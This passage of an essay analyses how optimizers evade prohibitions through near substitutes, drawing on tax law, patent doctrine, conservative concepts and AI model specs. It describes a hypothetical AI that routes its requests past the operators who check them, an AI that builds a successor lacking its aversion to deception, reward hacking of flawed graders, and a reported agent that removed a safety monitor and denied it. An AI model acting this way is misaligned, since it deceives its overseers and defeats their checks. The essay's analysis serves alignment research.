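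Another part of the system handles stalled reasoning. It translates the problem into an abstract form and solves it there, a method that has worked on many other problems. Here it represents the laboratory, the operators and the delays as a network of points and weighted links, and searches for a route to the goal. The best route is to send a dozen small requests first and then submit the long one on a particular weekday, which in effect gets the AI's instructions past the people who check them.

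No single step looked like deception. The aversion had formed around thoughts about people and had never been applied to diagrams. Extending it to diagrams would be risky, because the AI uses them to plan network traffic and play strategy games. Soares also describes an extreme case where the AI decides it isn't clever enough and writes another AI to do the job. The second AI doesn't inherit the aversion, and leaving it out wasn't itself a deceptive thought. This resembles the step in Yudkowsky's happiness story where the AI builds a separate system to administer heroin.

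Soares thinks the trouble in the story comes from the fact that deceiving its operators really would serve the AI's goals. People look for deceptiveness in the AI's thoughts, he thinks, but this fact lies outside them. A system that gets better at noticing useful facts will have more and more ways to discover this one. He sees two ways out. Developers can build an AI whose goals deception wouldn't serve, or make sure it never combines its skills in a way that uncovers the benefit. He thinks many people are counting on the second without realizing how well they would have to understand the AI's mind.

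The abstract plan is near the forbidden one in causes and effects but far from it in form, and the learned ban works on form. Small-scale evidence from Hu and colleagues is consistent with this, since a trick that looked like ordinary test settings spread more easily than one that didn't.

A critic replied that the story gives the AI only one goal. An AI that also wanted to be honest would use its intelligence for both goals, so it would look for ways a plan might mislead people and be pleased to catch them. The critic's example of a stable mixture of goals is an agent that maximizes $\log A + \log B$, where $A$ might be its progress on the task and $B$ its honesty. If an honest plan has $A = 10$ and $B = 1$, and a deceptive one has $A = 100$ and $B = 0.01$, then with logarithms to base 10 the honest plan scores $1 + 0 = 1$ and the deceptive one $2 - 2 = 0$. An agent that cared only about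 $A$, with a filter to block deceptive thoughts, would choose the deceptive plan whenever the filter missed it.

This still requires the agent's idea of honesty to be close to the human one. A defender of Soares's view answered that "avoid deception" is a harder training target than a concrete project like designing a protein, because deception is a large and varied category, and perhaps not a natural one. Rough reward methods are therefore likely to produce a strong desire for the project and a set of flinches about deception, which the AI may treat as obstacles when it later reflects on what it wants. The critic agreed that this could happen but saw no reason why it must.

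### Who searches the edge of a ban?

Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, thinks much of this worry comes from imagining the wrong kind of agent. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. The first cares about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. This child's best plan is the one she would rate highest, which may well be one that fools her. The second child cares about working hard. If his friends start talking about a video game before class, he expects to daydream about it later, so he makes an excuse and leaves.

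Turner lists nearest unblocked strategies among the problems to expect with the first child. The second child has no reason to look for an activity that barely counts as hard work, because finding one wouldn't give him anything he wants. His idea of hard work doesn't need to be perfect. Turner compares two people obsessed with diamonds, where one prefers pink stones and the other white, but both will end up making diamonds.

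In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope makes a similar point about chatbots. Users search for prompts that get ChatGPT to break its rules, but ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts. Enough pain or hunger might make any decent person do something terrible, but we don't call everyone immoral because of that. Pope thinks we should judge a system by whether it moves towards or away from situations that would break its values. A defence against computer attacks that works 99% of the time soon becomes useless because attackers adapt to it. Pope thinks a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because nothing is trying to defeat it.

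A small error in the learned category matters much more when the robot's search favors plans that the category misses. Suppose the category covers 99% of the ways to break a vase. If the robot gains nothing from breaking vases and comes across one such plan by chance while cleaning, there is a 1% chance that its category misses the plan. Now suppose that the robot is optimized only to finish quickly, that plans which break vases are always faster, and that it checks them one by one until it finds one its category doesn't cover. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding one among $N$ plans is $1 - 0.99^N$, which is about 10% for 10 plans, 63% for 100 and over 99.99% for 1,000.

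Turner accepts that even the second child can be fooled if something else is searching for ways to fool him. For a trained model, a user could do this, but the training process could do it too. Pope advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions, which is hard to avoid when the grader can't recognize them. A model that would never look for a gap in the grader may still exploit one by chance during training, receive full reward and become more likely to do it again. Turner himself holds that reward shapes what an agent comes to value, so a grader with gaps could gradually make the second child more like the first.

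We don't yet know how long a good aversion to these tricks would last in training with a flawed grader that rewards them. The documents that Hu and colleagues used are a weak test, because a model can learn that developers disapprove of a trick without coming to dislike the trick itself. A fairer test would first train a model to avoid the tricks when honest work is rewarded, check that it also avoids them in unfamiliar tasks, and only then train it with the flawed grader.

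## How can a prohibition be written to cover the alternatives?

In the example of six ways to raise reported happiness, a ban lowers the optimizer's score by between 2 and 30 points, depending only on where people draw the line. Tax lawyers, patent courts and AI researchers have all looked for rules that can't be evaded by a small change of plan.

### Put the line in a gap

Taxpayers look for the cheapest arrangement the law allows, so tax law has a long record of people avoiding the lines it draws. The legal scholar David Weisbach (1999) explains in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* that the problem usually starts when the law treats two things differently, such as selling an asset and keeping it, and people can do many things that fall in between. Wherever the line goes, arrangements just on either side of it are close substitutes, so some people will switch to the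 one taxed less.

Switching to an untaxed alternative is wasteful even when it's legal. In Weisbach's example, wheat and barley each cost $1 a bushel and people buy 100 bushels of each. A 30% tax on wheat would raise $30 if people kept buying the same amounts. If they buy only 50 bushels of wheat and spend the rest on barley, the government collects $15. People lose more than $15 because they are eating barley when they would rather have wheat. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, this extra loss, which economists call the deadweight loss, is half the 30-cent tax times the 50 bushels of wheat they gave up, or $7.50.

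Weisbach's main example is the US tax on corporations, which partnerships don't pay. The government used to tell the two apart by four features it thought typical of corporations, such as centralized management and an unlimited life. He calls this the platonic approach, because it looks for the essential meaning of a word. Lawyers responded by setting up businesses that worked like corporations but lacked the features. For example, a business didn't count as having an unlimited life if a member's death would dissolve it, but the surviving members could agree to carry on. In 1996 the government dropped the four features and, roughly, asked only whether the public could trade shares in the business. A company that needs to sell shares to the public can't easily give up public trading.

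To compare the two rules, Weisbach imagines ten businesses that would each owe $100 as corporations.

| | Four features | Public trading |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses taxed if none of them changed | 10 | 6 |
| Businesses that reorganize to avoid the tax | 4 | 1 |
| Tax collected | $600 | $500 |
| Money spent on avoidance | $260 | $80 |

The old rule collects $100 more, but businesses spend an extra $180 avoiding it.

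Weisbach warns that a line can also be too hard to cross. Suppose four businesses each spend $20 to avoid the old four-feature rule, while only one business avoids the new public-trading rule, spending $99 to do so. The new rule then wastes $99, compared with $80 under the old one, even though fewer businesses avoid it.

Unlike a tax, a ban raises no revenue, and the people who write it may welcome a switch to a harmless replacement. But they have the same reason as tax lawmakers to avoid drawing a line between close substitutes. *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law* (Weisbach, 2000) models the problem and concludes that the law should generally tax an item like its closest substitutes. For a ban, this means extending the forbidden category until the best option outside it is a poor substitute. In the happiness example, the obvious place to stop is between electrical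 stimulation at 97 and flattering media at 70.

This method draws the line by nearness in payoff without considering harm, so it may prohibit options that people value, such as morphine in hospitals, and allow others they dislike, such as flattery.

A gap may also exist only because nobody has filled it yet. Limited liability companies, the most important way around the four features, appeared in the 1980s, and Weisbach notes that some financial transactions developed solely because of tax rules. The 27-point gap in the happiness example likewise describes only the six options listed. In a rich domain, an optimizer may find an unlisted option worth 90.

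People can also write rules without a sharp line. Economists call a sudden jump in treatment a notch. *Buenas Notches*, a critical review of notches in tax policy, gives the example of Medicaid, a US health programme that people lose if they earn more than a set amount. *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Fox and Goldin, 2020) contrasts such lines with scales on which treatment changes gradually.

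A penalty can also increase with an option's nearness to what is prohibited. Suppose people rate how close each option is to heroin, with 1 for heroin, 0.9 for the unnamed opioid, 0.6 for electrical stimulation, 0.2 for flattery and 0 for the rest, and the penalty is 100 times the rating. After the penalty, the opioid scores 8, stimulation 37, flattery 50, curing a disease 60 and parties 40, so the optimizer chooses to cure a disease. If people had rated stimulation at 0.3 because it isn't a drug, it would score 67 and the optimizer would choose it. A graded penalty removes the advantage of falling just outside a prohibition, but people still have to rate the nearness of every option, including ones they haven't thought of.

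### Define the ban by what the thing does

A patent is also a kind of ban, since it forbids everyone else to make, use or sell what its claims describe. Competitors have a strong motive to copy the invention and change one detail so that the claims no longer describe their product. US courts can still rule against them under the doctrine of equivalents.

In *Graver Tank v. Linde Air Products* (1950), the patent covered a welding material containing silicates of alkaline earth metals, a group that includes magnesium but not manganese. A rival replaced the magnesium with manganese. The Supreme Court ruled that this still infringed the patent, because the rival's product did substantially the same job in substantially the same way and got the same result. The Court also considered whether experts would have known that the two ingredients were interchangeable.

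The test measures nearness by causes and effects. A nitazene would easily count as equivalent to fentanyl, though it probably wouldn't under the drug analogue law. Paying humans to administer heroin would also count as equivalent to administering it directly. Flattery gets much the same result as heroin in the happiness example, but in a different way.

Electrical stimulation is harder to classify. The electrode is equivalent to heroin if the "way" is acting directly on the brain's reward circuits, but not if it is binding to opioid receptors. The test therefore still depends on how generally someone describes the mechanism, much as Goodman's complaint about similarity would suggest. In *Warner-Jenkinson v. Hilton Davis* (1997), the Supreme Court acknowledged that the three-part test may suit mechanical devices but is often a poor guide for other inventions.

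Courts also limit the doctrine, because competitors need to be able to read a patent and know what they may do. The patent in *Warner-Jenkinson* covered a way of purifying dyes at a pH from about 6 to 9, and a rival worked at a pH of 5. The Court kept the doctrine but told judges to apply it to each element of a claim separately, so that nobody can use a general resemblance to ignore an element. The inventors had added the pH range while applying for the patent. The upper limit kept their process clear of an earlier one that worked above 9, but nobody could say why they had chosen 6 as the lower limit. The Court said judges should presume such an unexplained limit rules out equivalents, unless the patent owner shows otherwise.

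Under *Festo v. Shoketsu* (2002), an inventor who narrows a claim to get a patent is presumed to have given up everything between the original claim and the narrower one, but can still enforce the patent against an equivalent that nobody could have foreseen at the time. The law thus excuses gaps that the writer couldn't have anticipated.

This division makes sense between competitors, who deserve fair warning, but less sense for a ban on an AI system, because a gap that developers should have foreseen hurts people just as much as one they couldn't have. Developers could therefore drop some of the courts' limits, though users would find the system's refusals harder to predict.

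A functional ban also needs somebody who can recognize when something serves the banned function. Patent courts compare two finished products with the help of experts, and they can award damages afterwards. The penalty in *Countdown-Code* worked because comparing two files was enough to show whether the model had cheated. Nobody has a check that simple for a ban on "deceiving people".

### Permit only what resembles approved cases

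People can show a system examples of what it may do and have it stay close to them, instead of listing what it mustn't do. Yudkowsky calls this a conservative concept, and Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains it with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category, and 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest category that fits is "all odd numbers", but it also includes −1 and 9 to the power of 999. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" also fits and includes only nine numbers, while "primes from 3 to 19" includes seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" includes four, but it can't produce anything new. A conservative learner looks for a category that is both simple and small.

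In his practical example, someone shows an AI five burritos and five other things and asks it for a new burrito that is safe to eat. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, its burrito could be poisonous, because none of the five other things was a poisoned burrito. The person could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a bad example, then one with ricin, then one with radioactive iodine, and still miss the next poison. With a conservative concept, the person only needs to show burritos that happen to be fine, and the AI has to make a sixth that resembles them without copying every molecule.

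Yudkowsky wants the category "burrito" to cover real burritos, not pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a good one. He would apply the same caution to plans. The AI should buy ingredients and cook them, because that is how people usually make burritos, rather than build molecular machines to assemble one. If an unusual step seems much better, the AI could flag it and ask.

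Another way to keep a category small is to penalize its size. *Open-Category Classification* proposes adding a penalty for the share of all possible inputs that a classifier assigns to any known class, so that it answers "I don't know" to nearly everything else. A commenter had considered multiplying the error by this share instead of adding it, but realized that a classifier could then get a perfect score by calling everything unknown.

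Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, put a number on how far a system strays from its examples in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that burrito $x$ would turn up in the ordinary way, as learned from the examples, and $q(x)$ the probability that the system makes it. The system's "bits of unnaturalness" are

$$n = \max_x \log_2 \frac{q(x)}{b(x)}.$$

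No burrito is then more than $2^n$ times as likely as it would ordinarily be. If $c(x)$ is the harm a burrito does, and harm is never negative, then $\sum_x q(x)\,c(x) \le 2^n \sum_x b(x)\,c(x)$, so the average harm rises by at most the same factor. If ordinary burritos do an average of 1 cent of harm, a system with 3 bits does an average of at most 8 cents.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of bits rises. At 20 bits, the limit on harm is about $10,000 per burrito. Bits also add up when a system makes several burritos independently, so ten burritos at 3 bits each come to 30 bits for the batch. Taylor also worries that a system could be paralysed, because every new way of making burritos produces some that the old ways were unlikely to produce, though most of those are harmless. One commenter suggested choosing burritos that take little information to describe, but the reply was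 that these would be small, cold and crystalline.

Taylor's limit can be applied to the earlier table of starting probabilities, where training raised heroin from 0.1% to 71%, an increase of about 9.5 bits. Suppose developers allow only 3 bits, so that no option can become more than 8 times as likely as it was at the start. Heroin, the unnamed opioid and electrical stimulation can then reach at most 0.8%, 0.4% and 0.08%, even if nobody bans them. But the limit only holds back options that were rare at the start. Flattery started at 5%, so an optimizer that maximizes reward within the limit will raise it to 40% and put the remaining 59% on curing diseases.

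The examples can also mislead. In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, Armstrong (2017) imagines that cosmic rays raise the level of radioactive carbon-14 in food while people are collecting the example burritos, and that the level falls before the system starts cooking. No burrito the system can make resembles the examples, so its burritos are all infinitely unnatural. Developers might respond by giving it more options. But if bits of tin foil had got into some of the examples, a little metal would count as normal. The system could then fill its burritos with tiny metal machines that remove ordinary carbon, raising the share of carbon-14 and making the burritos more natural by Taylor's measure.

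Taylor asked whether burritos full of machines wouldn't be very unnatural themselves. Armstrong agreed, but pointed out that the measure ruled out normal burritos. He conceded that he could have chosen a better example. His general point still seems right, because a powerful optimizer may be able to reproduce an accidental feature of the examples that an honest cook can't.

Yudkowsky also worried that even a small category may contain something dangerous, which a system could find if it searches hard enough for the highest-scoring option that still counts as conservative. Suppose people approve of 20 parties, all of which served wine. A narrow category of parties like these excludes electrodes and heroin, but its highest-scoring party may be the one with the most wine. A permitted set limits how far an option may be from the approved parties, instead of how near it may come to heroin. That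 distance may be measured in form or in causes and effects, depending on which features the system learned. Payoff still decides which permitted option the system picks.

A permitted set can even contain what people most wanted to avoid. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a conservative planner tasked with producing smiles might use existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones. He proposes conservatism as one of several safety measures and doesn't expect it to be enough by itself.

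Christiano (2016) doubted that developers needed to build in this kind of caution. He felt hopeless about a system that must work out what people mean by "burrito" from examples alone. He preferred to define a burrito as whatever a judge would accept, where the judge is a process that people can run. If "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a system that earns reward from the judge will do well by sticking to it.

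Yudkowsky replied that a cautious generalization from samples looked much simpler than an ideal judge. He also asked whether the system might seize control of the ratings or use a poison that the judge's builders had never heard of. Christiano thought much depended on how powerful the judge has to be. If it needs to be only somewhat stronger than the system it judges, developers could run it on a random 1% of burritos with 50 times the system's resources, which would increase total resource use by only half. He thought a somewhat stronger judge would probably be enough, but he called finding a way for the judge to win the biggest open problem for his approach.

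### Give reasons and ask for judgement

Lawmakers often state a rule's purpose so that readers can apply it to cases nobody foresaw, and AI developers now do something similar. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training. Most of it explains which factors Claude should weigh, so that Claude can find the best action in situations that "rules might fail to anticipate". Anthropic compares this to trusting experienced senior professionals rather than giving them rigid checklists. It keeps a few hard constraints, things Claude should never do, and explains its reasoning because it wants Claude to understand and ideally agree.

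OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has more rules. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions. OpenAI says it isn't enough to tell a capable model to be helpful and safe, because people disagree about what that means and intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make. With only that instruction, people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would decide everything itself.

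OpenAI reorganized the Spec in October around five values, with faithfulness to human intent first. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't explicitly cover a situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of two opposite mistakes, in which a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases people didn't anticipate, while one that privately decides what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. The Spec therefore tells the model to raise considerations people may have missed, but not to treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made.

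Mowshowitz also points out a new rule that bars the model from getting around prohibitions through delegation or indirect action. This would cover two steps in Yudkowsky's happiness story, the separate system that administers heroin and the humans the AI pays to do it. It wouldn't obviously cover an electrode, which involves no delegation. To rule out the electrode, the model would have to understand why people banned heroin.

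When it works, giving the reason for a prohibition directly addresses which alternatives people would judge to be near the banned one, which none of the other methods does. A model that has learned why people banned heroin can assess whether the same reason rules out the electrode, before anyone adds a separate ban. Reasons can also help with bans that cover too much, such as one that keeps Fuller's truck out of the park.

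A prohibition defined by its purpose is less predictable than a list. Anyone can check what a system did against a list of forbidden drugs, but two careful readers can draw different conclusions from the same purpose. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that vague principles make alignment risky to scale up, and that any interpretation of them will depend on culture, language and era. It recommends adding human decisions on particular cases, drawn from many cultures and contexts, to show what the principles mean. OpenAI similarly compares its Spec to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to fill it in. The Spec therefore includes examples, many of them close to a difficult boundary, but Mowshowitz thinks many of the new ones have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in a hard case.

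Models may also fail to act on what they have read. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had said that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. One explanation, from OpenAI's March post, is that a model can produce the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

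### Do models apply written principles consistently?

If a principle is to cover cases nobody foresaw, different readers should at least apply it the same way to ordinary ones. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) tests this with written principles that language models derived from records of which answers people preferred. Different models then judged pairs of answers by these principles.

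| | Different models agree | One model agrees with itself |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the principle applies | 82.8% | 87.0% |
| Which answer it favours, if it applies | 72.2% | 80.5% |

On the second question, two judges voting by coin toss would agree half the time. The paper concludes that the meaning of a set of principles depends partly on the model that reads it. The figures support this, but much of the disagreement also occurs within each model. Different models disagreed on 27.8% of the votes, and one model disagreed with its own earlier votes on 19.5%, about 70% as often.

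More precise wording doesn't always help. A revised method produced principles that were less ambiguous but more complex, and there was less agreement on when they applied. Most of the drop came from GPT 5.4-nano, the weakest model in the test.

These tests measure how models interpret a principle, whereas *Model Spec Evals*, which OpenAI released in March, checks whether models behave as the Spec describes. It uses a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI reports broad improvement across successive models and attributes a small part of it to testing older models against newer policies. Because the scenarios come from statements already in the Spec, the results are weaker evidence about cases its writers never considered. *Reflect* (2026) evaluates models on principles that developers hadn't fine-tuned them to follow. That shows whether a model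 can follow an unfamiliar rule, which is a different skill from applying a familiar rule to an unfamiliar plan.

A model also has to apply the principle when breaking it is rewarded. Hu and colleagues' models learned the tricks even under the strictest wording, but this doesn't show that explanations are useless, because the models were small and "only dangerously misaligned AIs do this" isn't much of a reason. A better test would give a model a ban and the reason for it, reward a replacement that the wording allows but the reason rules out, and count how often the model uses it.

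Developers can at least look for unclear wording before an optimizer finds it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that gives the same written rules and real conversations to models from several companies. When the models disagree about a conversation, a program traces the disagreement to a section of the rules and drafts a revision for a person to review. The models have to come from different companies because related models share biases and may agree even when the wording is unclear.

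The method finds unclear cases such as Hart's toy car. It is less likely to find the electrode, because the judges may all agree that it isn't a drug.
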